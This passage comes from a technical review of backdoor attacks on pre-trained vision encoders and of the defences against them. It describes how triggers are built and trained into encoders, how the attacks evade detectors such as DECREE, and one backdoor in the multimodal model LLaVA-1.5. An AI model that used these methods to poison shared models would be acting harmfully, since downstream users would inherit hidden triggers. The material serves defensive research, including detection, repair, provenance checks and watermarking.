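| Banana | 99.00% | 99.60% |
| Umbrella | 93.80% | 90.90% |
| Orange | 87.50% | 91.40% |
| Zebra | 86.64% | 88.90% |

The best of the older attacks reached 6.90% in detection and 3.35% in segmentation. Pre-trained Trojan did not lower the clean detection score, but it lowered the segmentation score by 1.6 to 2 points. The banana trigger worked better on COCO than on ImageNet, though the encoder was never trained on COCO pictures. This may be because COCO has fewer classes to compete with "banana".

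All four targets are classes in both ImageNet and COCO. An attacker therefore has to guess a class that the user's detector will include, as with BadEncoder.

Two of the older attacks, Blended and WaNet, were poorly suited to this test. Blended lays a faint picture over the whole image and WaNet slightly warps it, so neither trigger has a particular location for a detector to draw a box around, and their failure was predictable. BadNets is a fairer comparison because it uses a patch of the same size, and the gap is just as wide for it. But the table does not include attacks designed to survive a change of task, such as Latent Backdoor or NeuBA.

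### When the user trains the encoder too

The success rates above apply only when the user freezes the whole encoder. Liu and colleagues also tested training part of it, by unfreezing the last one, two or three of ResNet-50's five stages. After six epochs on clean detection data, the ASR fell from 88.20% to below 20%.

Fine-tuning also improved detection on clean pictures, so a user who wants a better detector has a good reason to fine-tune, which weakens the backdoor. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that full fine-tuning on the user's data can remove the backdoor, although they kept the first two stages frozen in all these tests. They point out that the remaining 10–20% is still more than the older attacks achieved with a frozen encoder.

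The drop shows a limit of the texture idea, because it happened even though the user never changed the early layers, which detect most of the texture. The later layers must therefore have lost the link between that texture and the label "banana". Liu and colleagues suspect that the backdoor shares many neurons with ordinary predictions, so clean training disturbs it. Wang and colleagues attribute TransTroj's persistence to a similar overlap. Both explanations could be right, because clean training can strengthen or weaken a shared response, but neither group measured this effect.

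*SSL-OTA* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives further evidence that an encoder's backdoor can lose most of its effect when the user trains every layer of a detector. Its trigger, placed on a person, makes the detector label that person "dog". In the simpler of its two attacks, the attacker poisons 0.5% of the user's fine-tuning data. In the other, the attacker also supplies a backdoored encoder. To make this encoder, the attacker builds a working detector on a clean encoder, trains the detector on triggered people labelled "dog", and then extracts the encoder and publishes it.

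| User's data and model | ASR with poisoned data only | ASR with a backdoored encoder as well |
|---|---|---|
| VOC2007, detection | 72.56% | 86.55% |
| COCO, detection | 69.95% | 70.33% |
| COCO, Mask R-CNN | 70.51% | 71.63% |

The encoder added 14 points on VOC2007, a small dataset with 20 classes, and about one point or less on COCO. Wang, Yin and colleagues used the same training schedule for both, so longer fine-tuning does not explain the difference. The comparison covers only what the encoder adds to poisoned data, so it does not show what the encoder would achieve if the user's data were clean.

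Some users do keep the encoder frozen. In visual prompt learning, the user adapts a frozen model to a new task by training only a pattern of pixels, such as a border around each picture. *BADBONE* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) attacks models used in this way. The attacker alternates between training a prompt, as the user would, and poisoning the model with that prompt in place. The backdoor is meant to respond only when the input has both a trained prompt and the trigger. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, the attack succeeded 98.66% of the time. Yang and colleagues tested it only on classification, so their result supports the assumption of a frozen encoder but does not show that the backdoor would work in a detector.

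### What each part of the attack contributes

Liu and colleagues varied one part of the attack at a time, using ImageNet detection and a frozen ResNet-50.

| What they varied | Detection ASR |
|---|---|
| Background of the poisoned images | Photographs 20.35%, grey 66.21%, black 70.21%, white 88.20% |
| Width of the trigger | 40 pixels 42.10%, 60 pixels 67.34%, 80 pixels 88.20%, 100 pixels 89.84% |
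| Number of zebra photographs used for the texture | 5 photographs 14.80%, 10 photographs 41.70%, 20 photographs 65.10%, 40 photographs 91.40%, 60 photographs 88.98% |

Replacing the photographs behind the trigger with a plain background raised the success rate by 46 to 68 percentage points, which supports the explanation that the surroundings weaken the link. Grey and black backgrounds did 18 to 22 points worse than white, which suggests that the absence of objects is not the only factor. Liu and colleagues do not explain this difference.

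The trigger's texture also matters. With both bananas and strawberries, success rose when the trigger had the colours of the target class, and rose further when it had the class's full texture. The original picture mattered much less, since Hello Kitty, Pikachu, Doraemon and a flower all gave success rates above 79%.

Of the three settings of α, the moderate one worked best. The attack succeeded 88.42% of the time at that setting, compared with 34.62% when α was ten times smaller and 23.91% when it was ten times larger. Liu and colleagues suggest that too much style makes the trigger so similar to the target class that a backdoor is hard to embed. If the network already classifies a pattern as a banana, training it to do so would change its weights very little.

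The 80-pixel cartoon trigger is plainly visible, unlike the faint patterns that TransTroj and Poison-then-Hide use. A smaller trigger would be less noticeable, but halving the cartoon's width cut the success rate by more than half.

### Encoders trained without labels

Self-supervised training has no "banana" label to attach to the white images, so Liu and colleagues took a clean SimCLR encoder released by Google and trained it further with nearly the same objective as BadEncoder's. They used 40 banana photographs as the reference images and left out the term that keeps the features of those images close to the ones the clean encoder produces.

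In ImageNet classification, the attack succeeded 98.38% of the time, compared with 73.71% for BadEncoder. In COCO detection, the rates were 37.60% and 0.40%. The textured trigger and blank background evidently helped, but the attack was far weaker than with labelled training. The objective compares embeddings of whole images, so it may not control well enough which grid positions respond to the trigger.

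The detector built on the backdoored encoder also scored higher on clean pictures, at 51.23% compared with 46.63% for the one built on the clean encoder. The extra training may have caused this improvement. Liu and colleagues define the sample of ordinary images in that training as coming from the user's task, which an attacker would not normally have access to.

### Larger models and 3D detection

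ViTAEv2-B and ViTAEv2-H are vision transformers with about 0.1 and 0.6 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues did not have the resources to train them from scratch on poisoned data, so they trained the published clean models further on a small set of images, some of them poisoned. They froze the early layers to limit the loss of accuracy on clean images. In object detection on COCO, the attack succeeded 52.90% of the time with the smaller model and 55.60% with the larger one.

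The damage was still greater than with ResNet-50. The smaller model's classification accuracy fell from 84.71% to 80.76%, and its clean detection score fell from 54.60% to 50.10%. A user could notice such a drop by comparing the altered copy with published results for the original. These models are also small by current standards, since the largest DINOv3 encoder has more than ten times as many parameters as ViTAEv2-H.

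Results were weakest in 3D detection, where a model estimates the three-dimensional position and size of objects from a camera image. Liu and colleagues used KITTI, a collection of street scenes recorded from a car, and chose "car" as the target. The clean score in the table is average precision on the easiest group of objects.

| Detector | Clean score, clean encoder | Clean score, backdoored encoder | ASR, backdoored encoder |
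|---|---|---|---|
| SMOKE | 15.56 | 12.93 | 11.86% |
| ImVoxelNet | 24.10 | 19.10 | 10.40% |

The backdoor lowered these detectors' clean score by about a fifth and worked about one time in nine. Detectors with clean encoders never responded to the trigger, so the effect is real but small. Liu and colleagues show pictures with the trigger on walls and road signs and see potential for real-world attacks. The low success rate on recorded images is weak support for this, because a printed trigger would also have to work at different distances and angles and in different light.

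### Does the trigger already look like a banana?

In the preprint's table for the large models, the clean ViTAEv2-B has a strangely high classification ASR of 100%. Taken literally, this means the trigger made an unpoisoned network predict "banana" every time. The same model's detection ASR was only 0.70%. Liu and colleagues do not comment on either figure.

The 100% could be a misprint, since the two backdoored models in the same table have the same figure. It would also be a remarkable result for a trigger not optimised against ViTAEv2-B. But it could still be correct, because the trigger has the texture of a banana by design, and a patch 80 pixels wide fills about an eighth of a picture at the usual classification size of 224 × 224 pixels. A classifier has to give every picture some label, and "banana" may be the best match.

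A detector can label the same region "background", which may be why the clean detector almost never responded. The clean detector's 0.70% is therefore the relevant baseline for detection, and the altered weights account for about 52 of the 52.90 points. The zero rates for clean encoders in 3D detection support this.

Liu and colleagues did not report how often detectors with clean encoders responded to the trigger in the main ResNet-50 tests, but their test of different backgrounds gives indirect evidence. The textured trigger succeeded 20.35% of the time after training on ordinary photographs and 88.20% after training on white images. Resemblance to a banana alone cannot explain the 68-point difference, because both cases used the same kind of trigger. Resemblance alone could account for a success rate of at most about 20%, unless training on photographs made the network less responsive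 to the trigger than a clean one.

The classification results are harder to interpret. If a clean network already classifies every image with the trigger as "banana", a rate of 100% after poisoning is not evidence of a backdoor. An owner who used such a trigger as a watermark could wrongly conclude that unrelated models were copied from theirs.

### Tests for the backdoor

Liu and colleagues tried three backdoor detection methods on the ImageNet classifier, but not on the finished object detector. Neural Cleanse flags a model when its anomaly index is above 2. The clean model scored 1.638, the BadNets model 2.152 and theirs 1.927. Their model narrowly passed, with a score closer to the BadNets model's than to the clean model's. Because they tested only one model of each kind, this is weak evidence that the attack evades Neural Cleanse.

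AEVA needs only black-box access. It queries the model to estimate how adversarial changes to an image affect each class, then looks for a class with an abnormal peak. BadNets scored 4.568, above the threshold of 4 used here. Pre-trained Trojan scored −0.653, almost the same as the clean model's −0.651.

TeCo checks individual images instead of the model. It applies corruptions such as noise or blur at increasing strength and records the strength at which the predicted label changes. If that strength varies a lot from one corruption to another, the image probably contains a trigger. Liu and colleagues tested it on 1,300 clean images and 1,300 with triggers. They measured the result by AUROC, the chance that a method rates a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one. TeCo scored 0.93 on BadNets and 0.76 on the new attack, Pre-trained Trojan, where guessing would score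 0.5.

TeCo depends on a single label per image, so it does not apply to object detectors. For detectors, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced TRACE in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*. TRACE changes the foreground and background of an image and measures how much the confidence in each detected object varies. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, 2025) reports that reconstructing a trigger is harder from a detector than from a classifier, because the trigger's position varies and the model produces many outputs that go through further processing. Detectors are also hard to repair, according to *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026), because ordinary detection losses spread the correction over many predictions, most of them unrelated to the backdoor. The paper's method concentrates the correction on the predictions most relevant to the backdoor,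 using a small clean dataset and no knowledge of the attacker's goal.

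## Finding and removing backdoors in downloaded encoders

Someone who downloads an encoder usually knows neither the trigger nor the target class, and may have no image that contains the trigger. Defences are therefore based on detecting side effects of a backdoor, such as a small pattern that changes the output far more than it should, or an embedding that doesn't fit the image's content. The possible checks depend on whether the user has the encoder alone, a finished classifier, other encoders they trust, or the images that arrive once the model is in use.

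| Method | What the user needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | A finished classifier and clean images | A verdict on the model |
| CLIP-Inspector | A CLIP classifier, its list of classes and 1,000 unlabelled images | A verdict on the model, and a repair if the user also has labelled images |
| DECREE | The encoder and unlabelled images | A verdict on the encoder |
| Fine-Pruning | The model and clean images | A repaired model |
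| MIMIC | The encoder and about 4% as many clean images as it was trained on | A replacement encoder |
| DeDe | The encoder and images for training a decoder | A verdict on each incoming image |
| BackdoorIDS | The encoder | A verdict on each incoming image |
| Platonic Defense | The encoder's embeddings, trusted encoders and clean images | A verdict on each image, or a corrected embedding |

### Rebuilding the trigger from a classifier

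Neural Cleanse, from 2019, measures how much of a picture someone would have to cover to make a classifier f give the same answer for every picture. For each class c, the tester searches for a pattern t and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel. The search minimises

average of loss(f((1 − m)·x + m·t), c) + λ‖m‖₁

over clean images x. The first term is small when the model assigns the altered pictures to class c, and the second is the total size of the mask. A backdoor gives the search a shortcut, so the mask for the target class comes out unusually small.

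In a made-up example, the masks for nine classes cover between 88 and 110 pixels, and the mask for "truck" covers 21. The median of all ten is 98 pixels, and the median distance from it is 5. The truck mask is 77 pixels from the median. Its anomaly index is 77 divided by 1.48 times the median distance, or about 10, far above the threshold of 2.

This works only if the classifier includes the target class. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues planted a backdoor that targeted the digit one, then trained three classifiers on the same encoder. The anomaly index was 2.18 for the classifier of house numbers, but only 1.23 for everyday objects and 1.49 for traffic signs. A clean result on one user's task therefore doesn't mean the encoder is safe for another user's task.

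Neural Cleanse also misses faint triggers. Jindal and colleagues explain that it penalises the size of the mask, so its search tends to push a few pixels to extreme values instead of changing all of them slightly. On their backdoored CLIP models, it did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.495.

Their own method, CLIP-Inspector, lets every pixel change but by no more than 4 on the scale of 0 to 255. For each class c it looks for the pattern δ that minimises

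−average of [ℓ_c(x + δ) − the highest ℓ of any other class],

where ℓ is the similarity between the image and the description of a class. The images x have nothing to do with the classes. If a faint pattern pulls nearly all of them into one class, and the search finds it much more easily than for other classes, the model probably has a backdoor.

Jindal and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets, with one clean and four backdoored models for each. It found 38 of the 40 backdoored models and wrongly flagged one of the ten clean ones. The errors occurred on the three datasets where the models' accuracy on new classes was lowest (31% to 46%). Ten clean models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably. A scan of 50 classes took under an hour on a data-centre graphics processor, compared with six hours for Neural Cleanse.

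The rebuilt pattern can also help repair the model. When Jindal and colleagues added it to labelled images and retrained the model to answer correctly, the average attack success rate fell from 84% to 6%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. They also tried an attack designed to resist the search, in which the model responds to the exact trigger but not to close copies. CLIP-Inspector still detected it reliably, and the attack's own success rate dropped from 98% to 64%.

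The 50 classes in each scan always included the target. This is reasonable for a finished classifier, because its recipient has the full list of classes, but someone who downloads CLIP as a general-purpose encoder would have to guess which classes to scan.

### Searching an encoder without classes

DECREE, which Feng and colleagues published in 2023, needs no classes. It relies on the fact that a backdoored encoder gives images with the trigger very similar embeddings. In a clean encoder, adding the trigger to 1,024 random images raised the average cosine similarity between their embeddings from 0.22 to 0.29. In a backdoored encoder, adding the trigger raised it from 0.24 to 0.99.

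DECREE therefore looks for the smallest mask that makes unrelated pictures look alike to the encoder. If x′ᵢ is the i-th picture with the pattern added, the search minimises

‖m‖₁, subject to average of s(e(x′ᵢ), e(x′ⱼ)) > 0.99,

where the average runs over pairs of pictures. The tester then divides the size of the result by the largest size possible for an image. DECREE flags the encoder if this ratio is below 0.1, which roughly means that a pattern covering less than a tenth of the picture is enough.

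Feng and colleagues ran DECREE on 444 encoders, and it found 330 of the 333 backdoored ones and wrongly flagged 2 of the 111 clean ones. The three it missed were CLIP encoders with a backdoor tied to captions about the digit one. Several captions can describe the same target, so the triggered images form a looser cluster. A scan of a small encoder took 15 to 20 seconds. DECREE also separated clean from backdoored encoders when the search used pictures from a different dataset, which is useful because publishers often keep their training data private.

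These encoders were relatively easy to detect. About two thirds were small networks trained on CIFAR-10. Feng and colleagues kept only strong backdoors, with a success rate of at least 99% where the target was an image, and focused on fixed-patch triggers. They acknowledge that DECREE may miss triggers that cover the whole image and attacks with low success rates.

Feng and colleagues also built an attack to evade DECREE by training the encoder to keep the embeddings of triggered images apart. This encoder scored 0.14 and passed the test, but the attack's success rate fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. They see this trade-off as evidence that DECREE is robust, though many attackers would still be satisfied with a backdoor that passes inspection and works about 70% of the time.

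### Repairing or replacing the encoder

A user can also try to remove a backdoor without first proving that it exists. Fine-Pruning, from 2018, prunes neurons that clean images rarely activate and then fine-tunes the rest of the network on clean data.

In *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared several repair methods, giving each the same 2,000 clean images. They repaired the encoder first, then trained classifiers on it. The table shows averages over six combinations of training data and task.

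| Repair | BadEncoder: clean accuracy | BadEncoder: ASR | SSL-Backdoor: clean accuracy | SSL-Backdoor: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 97.7% | 72.9% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning only | 68.2% | 17.5% | 70.4% | 16.9% |
| Fine-Pruning | 69.6% | 21.0% | 70.4% | 20.5% |
| Retraining against DECREE's pattern | 68.7% | 78.1% | 65.9% | 14.7% |
| MIMIC | 76.8% | 8.1% | 74.5% | 9.8% |

Fine-Pruning removed slightly less of the backdoor than fine-tuning alone, so the pruning step seems to have contributed little. DECREE detects BadEncoder well, but its pattern was a poor basis for repairing the encoder. A rough copy of the trigger can be enough to detect a backdoor but not to remove it through training.

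MIMIC, a method by Han and colleagues, replaces the suspect encoder instead of repairing it. The user creates a "student" network of the same design with random weights and trains it to imitate the suspect encoder, the "teacher", on clean pictures. Clean pictures do not activate the backdoor, so the student should learn the useful features without it.

A student trained mainly to reproduce the teacher's embeddings still gave the target class for 69% of triggered images. Han and colleagues therefore also train the student to match the teacher's attention maps, which show where in a picture each layer responds. They give more weight to layers whose output has high mutual information with the final embedding, because they think these layers hold the useful features.

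The MIMIC paper supports this weighting with a proof that mutual information rises from layer to layer. But the proof applies to any network in which each layer feeds the next, and it does not separate useful features from a backdoor. The paper also reports very low mutual information for triggered images, but that would follow from all triggered images having nearly the same embedding, wherever in the network the backdoor is. The measured drop in attack success supports MIMIC better than this theory does.

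Average accuracy rose slightly, but accuracy fell on some tasks. Against BadEncoder, MIMIC improved accuracy on house numbers by about 7 points but reduced it by 2 to 4 points on every other task. The remaining attack success probably does not come from the backdoor, since Han and colleagues found that clean classifiers assign a similar share of triggered images to the target class.

MIMIC will be harder to use on large encoders. The tests used ResNet-18 networks trained on small images, where 4% of the training set was 2,000 images. For CLIP, 4% would be 16 million image-text pairs, and the user would have to train the replacement encoder from random weights.

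Jin and colleagues used a clean reference encoder as the teacher in their tests, so their results do not show whether the original MIMIC can remove a dormant backdoor.

### Inspecting incoming images

A user can leave the encoder as it is and reject suspicious images instead. DeDe trains a decoder to fill in the hidden parts of an image from its visible parts and its embedding. If an image of a bird contains a trigger for "truck", the embedding describes a truck, so the decoder fills in the image badly. DeDe rejects images with a large reconstruction error. It works best when the decoder's training images resemble the encoder's, but users often don't know what the encoder was trained on.

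BackdoorIDS, a method from 2026, needs only the encoder and the input image. It divides the image into a 16 × 16 grid and masks one square after another in random order until three quarters are covered. The encoder produces an embedding at each step. With a clean image, the embedding usually changes gradually because it depends on many parts of the image. With a triggered image, the embedding hardly changes at first because the trigger determines nearly all of it. Once the mask covers enough of the trigger to disable it, the embedding jumps to a different region of the embedding space.

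The method detects this jump with DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points within a set radius of one another. The radius is the average cosine distance between the first five embeddings multiplied by a factor s, which is 5 for the small encoders in the tests. In a hypothetical example, the first five embeddings of a clean picture are 0.02 apart on average, so the radius is 0.1. Later steps are of similar size, so all the embeddings form one group. For a triggered picture, the early distance is 0.001, so the radius is 0.005. A later jump of 0.3 splits the embeddings into two groups, and BackdoorIDS flags the picture.

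*BackdoorIDS* compares the two methods on four attacks, including DRUPE and BadVision. DRUPE is a variant of BadEncoder that makes triggered embeddings look more like clean ones. The model LLaVA-1.5 describes pictures and answers questions about them, and BadVision makes it report an aeroplane that isn't there. In each test set, 5% of the images contained triggers.

| Attack and encoder | BackdoorIDS: triggered images found | BackdoorIDS: false alarms | DeDe: triggered images found | DeDe: false alarms |
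|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, ResNet-18 | 95.8% | 17.4% | 89.0% | 18.5% |
| DRUPE, ResNet-34 | 82.8% | 19.2% | 69.9% | 20.9% |
| BadCLIP, CLIP with ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 28.4% | 70.2% | 25.3% |
| BadCLIP, CLIP with a vision transformer | 95.8% | 25.8% | 55.1% | 28.0% |
| BadVision, LLaVA-1.5 | 97.0% | 23.8% | 7.0% | 29.7% |

BackdoorIDS found more triggered images than DeDe in every test. DeDe's decoder was trained on STL-10, a set of fairly small photographs of objects, which may partly explain its poor results on the larger models.

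False alarms are a serious problem in both tests. In the BadEncoder test, one image in 20 had a trigger, and about three quarters of the images that BackdoorIDS flagged were clean. If only one image in 10,000 had a trigger, the user would reject about 1,700 clean images for each triggered one. When rejected clean images are counted as errors, accuracy fell from 79% to 66% in the BadEncoder test and from 75% to 56% in the DRUPE test.

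A coarser grid may be a better choice. With an 8 × 8 grid, false alarms for the CLIP vision transformer fell from 25.8% to 6.7%, but the share of triggered images found also fell, from 95.8% to 86.4%. The user must also choose s to suit the encoder; the researchers used 50 instead of 5 for CLIP and LLaVA-1.5. Heavy JPEG compression made detection fail on the CLIP vision transformer.

BackdoorIDS took 0.03 seconds per image on the small encoders, 0.2 seconds on CLIP and 3.2 seconds on LLaVA-1.5, which takes about 10 seconds to answer. DeDe was faster, not counting the time to train its decoder. The experiments do not include an attacker who knows about BackdoorIDS. Such an attacker might train the trigger to lose its effect gradually as the mask grows, which would make the jump smaller.

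### Comparing with trusted encoders

Large encoders trained separately tend to agree on which pictures are similar. *The Platonic Defense* uses this agreement to check a suspect encoder: if its embedding of a picture does not fit the embeddings from encoders the user trusts, the picture may contain a trigger. The name comes from the "Platonic representation hypothesis", the idea that large models converge on a shared representation of reality.

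A transformer network takes the suspect encoder's embedding and those of K trusted encoders, and turns them into comparable vectors h and h₁, …, h_K. It then computes an energy

E = −α × (average of cos(h, hₖ)) − β,

where α and β are learned constants. Training on clean images lowers E when all the embeddings come from the same picture and raises it when they come from different pictures. A high energy on a new image is a warning. A second version of the network can also correct the suspect embedding, moving it in small steps towards one that fits the trusted encoders.

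The researchers prove that, for an ideal energy function, the average gap between mismatched and matched embeddings is at least the mutual information between the suspect and trusted encoders. The more the encoders agree on clean images, the easier it is to detect a mismatch. However, the proof assumes that an attack gives an image the embedding of a randomly chosen ordinary picture. A real attacker sends every triggered image to one chosen region, which could be close to the correct one. The proof therefore explains why the method can work, but it does not guarantee that the method will detect a particular backdoor.

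In the main tests, the trusted encoders were DINOv2 and the image half of SigLIP2, a model trained on images and text. The researchers planted seven backdoors in a vision transformer trained on images alone. Correcting the embeddings reduced the average attack success rate from 99.2% to 3.4%, although one attack still worked 18% of the time. Clean accuracy rose slightly to 77.5%. The model gave the right answer for 66.5% of triggered images, compared with 0.6% without the defence. In tests of two backdoors in CLIP, attack success fell to zero.

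*The Platonic Defense* reports how well the energy ranks triggered images above clean ones, but not how many clean images a user would reject at a particular threshold. This makes its detection results hard to compare with BackdoorIDS's false alarms. Correcting embeddings has the practical advantage that users don't have to reject images.

The method also needs much more computation than the encoder alone. Each picture must pass through two more encoders, and correcting its embedding takes 20 steps. By a rough count from its published dimensions, the transformer's main layers have about 340 million weights, four times as many as the encoder it protects. A user who already has two good, trusted encoders could often use one of them instead of the suspect one. The defence makes more sense when the suspect encoder does something the others can't, or when replacing it would mean rebuilding a working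 system.

The result also depends on which encoders the user trusts. The researchers tested a version with four trusted encoders and let the attacker compromise some of them. With one compromised, attack success stayed at zero in three of the four cases. When the compromised encoder was SigLIP2, attack success rose to 25.7% and accuracy fell from 62.5% to 32.7%. With both SigLIP2 and DINOv2 compromised, attack success reached 70.3%.

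### Attacks that imitate clean features

DECREE depends on the embeddings of triggered images forming an unusually tight cluster. Tao and colleagues designed DRUPE, published in 2024, to avoid this by giving the embeddings of triggered images nearly the same distribution as those of clean ones. If the embeddings of triggered images are spread out like those of ordinary truck pictures, a user's classifier will still label the images as trucks, but a detector will have no tight cluster to find. Feng and colleagues' attack against DECREE used a cruder form of the same idea.

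INACTIVE (2025) uses a trigger that people cannot see. Neural Cleanse and DECREE would probably have trouble reconstructing it, as they did with the trigger from Poison-then-Hide.

Both of the 2026 defences for incoming images were tested on DRUPE. BackdoorIDS detected 82.8% of DRUPE's triggered images, its lowest rate for any attack, and DeDe's rate was also lower for DRUPE than for BadEncoder. The two tests used different networks and tasks, so feature matching may not explain the whole drop. About half of the DRUPE images that BackdoorIDS missed also failed to activate the backdoor, and attack success after filtering was 7.6%. The main Platonic Defense test included DRUPE among its seven attacks. This defence checks whether an image's embedding fits trusted encoders' representations of the same image. An attacker cannot pass this check just by matching the overall distribution of clean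 embeddings.

Neither *BackdoorIDS* nor *The Platonic Defense* includes INACTIVE in its tests. Both cover other triggers that spread over the whole image, such as BadVision's and CTRL's, so there is some reason to expect the two defenses to work against INACTIVE.

### Official sources, hashes and signatures

Users can also check where a file came from. Downloading from the publisher's own page protects against the lookalike copies that Liu and colleagues describe. Comparing the file's cryptographic hash, a secure form of checksum, with the published one can reveal whether the file was altered. But if the hash is published on the same page as the file, an intruder who can replace one can probably replace both.

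A digital signature addresses this weakness. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who changes the file cannot produce a valid signature without the private key. The user still needs a reliable way to learn which public key belongs to the publisher.

Safe file formats protect against malicious code in a model file, not against backdoors in the model's weights. Python's pickle format, long a common way to store weights, can run code when someone opens the file. The safetensors format stores only arrays of numbers and a description of them, so loading it does not run code from the file. An encoder's backdoor is stored in those numbers, so it works just as well in safetensors as in pickle.

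None of these checks shows that the weights are free of backdoors. A malicious publisher can sign a backdoored encoder, and an honest publisher can sign one without knowing that somebody poisoned its training images. In the attack that Carlini and Terzis tested, for example, the trainer would have had no reason not to sign.

Signing also helps only if publishers sign their models and users check the signatures. In 2025 Hugging Face, the largest public model hub, let publishers sign their uploads but did not require it. In *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that provenance systems for generative AI depend on coordination between institutions that does not yet exist.

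Hashes also let users share test results. If a laboratory scans an encoder and publishes the file's hash with its findings, anyone whose copy has the same hash knows that the findings apply to it. Fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash, so the findings do not apply to the fine-tuned model.

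## Using a backdoor to mark a model or a dataset

A backdoor that survives fine-tuning can identify a fine-tuned copy of a model, which a hash cannot do. The planted response to the trigger is evidence of copying only if unrelated models respond differently. Testing unmarked models is therefore as important as measuring the detection rate on marked ones.

### Trigger sets for classifiers

In *Turning Your Weakness into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) marked classifiers with a set of abstract pictures. The owner assigns a label to each picture, trains the classifier to give those labels, and keeps the set secret.

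Suppose the set has 100 pictures and the owner draws each label at random from ten classes. An unrelated classifier would match about 10 of the labels, and the chance of matching 90 or more is below 1 in 10⁷⁰. This holds however the classifier treats abstract pictures, because the owner chose the labels at random.

An encoder does not assign labels. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Watermarking Pre-trained Encoders in Contrastive Learning* that an encoder's owner does not know which classes a copier will use, and usually sees only the finished classifier's outputs. The owner therefore needs a response that is recognisable whatever the classes are.

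### Making triggered images go wrong

Wu and colleagues' solution is to make the trigger change the classifier's answer, no matter what it changes to. They start from a clean encoder e and train a marked copy e′ to minimise L_u + ηL_p, where

L_u = average of s(e(x), e′(x + t))

L_p = −average of s(e(x), e′(x)).

Here s is cosine similarity, t is the trigger and η is a weight. L_u pushes the embedding of each triggered image away from the original's, and L_p is the same as BadEncoder's L₂.

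In the earlier two-dimensional example, the head predicts "truck" if z₁ − z₂ is positive. If the trigger moves a truck from (4, 1) to (−4, −1), its score falls from 3 to −3 and the prediction changes to "bird". If the trigger moves a bird from (1, 4) to (−1, −4), the prediction changes to "truck".

To test a suspect model, the owner collects images suited to its task, sends each one with and without the trigger, and counts how often the label changes. The table shows the percentage of labels that changed. The last column is for a marked encoder tested with a different trigger.

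| Encoder and task | Unmarked | Marked | Marked, wrong trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, objects | 22.1 | 91.8 | 8.3 |
| SimCLR, traffic signs | 37.4 | 93.4 | 22.3 |
| SimCLR, house numbers | 54.9 | 80.1 | 41.9 |
| MoCo v2, objects | 7.0 | 90.5 | 8.2 |
| MoCo v2, traffic signs | 12.5 | 93.9 | 9.3 |
| MoCo v2, house numbers | 4.5 | 84.4 | 2.2 |

One unmarked classifier changed its answer for more than half of the images. Its trigger was 10 pixels wide on 32-pixel-wide pictures of house numbers, so it may have hidden part of a digit. The classifier was also only 67% accurate, and a weak classifier changes its answers easily. A threshold of 70% would separate all six pairs, but six unmarked classifiers are too few to estimate a false positive rate. Wu and colleagues list reducing false positives as future work.

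The wrong-trigger column suggests a stronger test. An owner could draw the secret trigger at random from a large set of similar patterns, then compare the suspect model's response to that trigger with its responses to the other patterns. As with randomly chosen labels, this comparison would account for the suspect model's quirks.

The trigger still changed 82% to 87% of answers after the copier fine-tuned every layer. Marking changed clean accuracy by at most about two points, and sometimes raised it. However, the mark is easy to forge because any pattern that reliably misleads the model would also pass the test.

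In *AWEncoder*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) compute a faint pattern that misleads the unmarked encoder, then train the encoder to resist it. A copy can then be identified because its answers stay the same when the pattern is added. On ImageNet pictures, the pattern changed 69.5% of labels with the unmarked encoder and 3.9% with the marked one. But this unmarked encoder seems to be the same one the pattern was computed to mislead. An unrelated encoder might also resist the pattern, and the test would then wrongly identify it as a copy. Marking also lowered accuracy by up to 3.5 points.

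### Giving every triggered image the same label

Lv, Li and colleagues (2022), in *SSL-WM*, instead make all triggered images look alike to the encoder. To the normal training loss they add

L_wm = −Σ s(e(xᵢ + t), e(xⱼ + t)), with the sum over all pairs of different images.

A classifier built on this encoder will usually give all triggered images the same label. The owner does not choose this label or need to know it in advance. To make this work on unfamiliar tasks, Lv and colleagues train the mark on 8,000 images from several collections, excluding the one that the copier will use.

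The share of triggered images that get the most common label would be a simple measure, but what counts as unusual depends on the number of classes. Lv and colleagues therefore measure how varied the labels are. If pᵢ is the share of a batch that the classifier assigns to class i, the batch has the Shannon entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

This is 0 if every image gets the same label. With ten classes it is at most 3.32, when all ten are equally common. The owner computes H for several clean batches, each with equal numbers from every class, and for one triggered batch. The outlier index has the same form as Neural Cleanse's anomaly index:

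(median of all H − H of the triggered batch) ÷ (1.4826 × MAD),

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance from the median. Lv and colleagues claim ownership if the index is above 3.

Suppose six clean batches have entropies of 3.26, 3.28, 3.29, 3.30, 3.31 and 3.32. In the triggered batch, 90% of images get one label and 10% get another, so its entropy is 0.47. The median of the seven values is 3.29 and the MAD is 0.02. The index is 2.82 ÷ 0.0297, or about 95, which is strong evidence that the trigger has an effect.

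The test can also give a positive result when the trigger has only a weak effect. Suppose the trigger is a coloured patch and an unrelated classifier assigns 25% of the patched images to one class, spreading the rest evenly. The entropy is 3.19 and the index is 3.4, so the owner would claim a model that has no mark.

Lv and colleagues reason that an index above 3 makes it at least 99.7% probable that a model is marked, because 99.7% of a normal distribution lies within three standard deviations of the mean. But the clean batches only show how much entropy varies from batch to batch. Only tests on unmarked models can show how much the trigger alone would change such a model's answers.

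In Lv and colleagues' tests, no unmarked model scored above 1.22. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2026) retested the scheme in *ArmSSL* and reported values of 1.72 to 4.53 for unmarked models and 17.56 to 31.43 for marked ones. If they computed the same index, at least one unmarked model exceeded the threshold of 3 and would be wrongly identified as marked. A threshold of 5 would avoid that error but would miss three of the 19 marked image classifiers in the original tests, because those three scored between 3.67 and 4.22.

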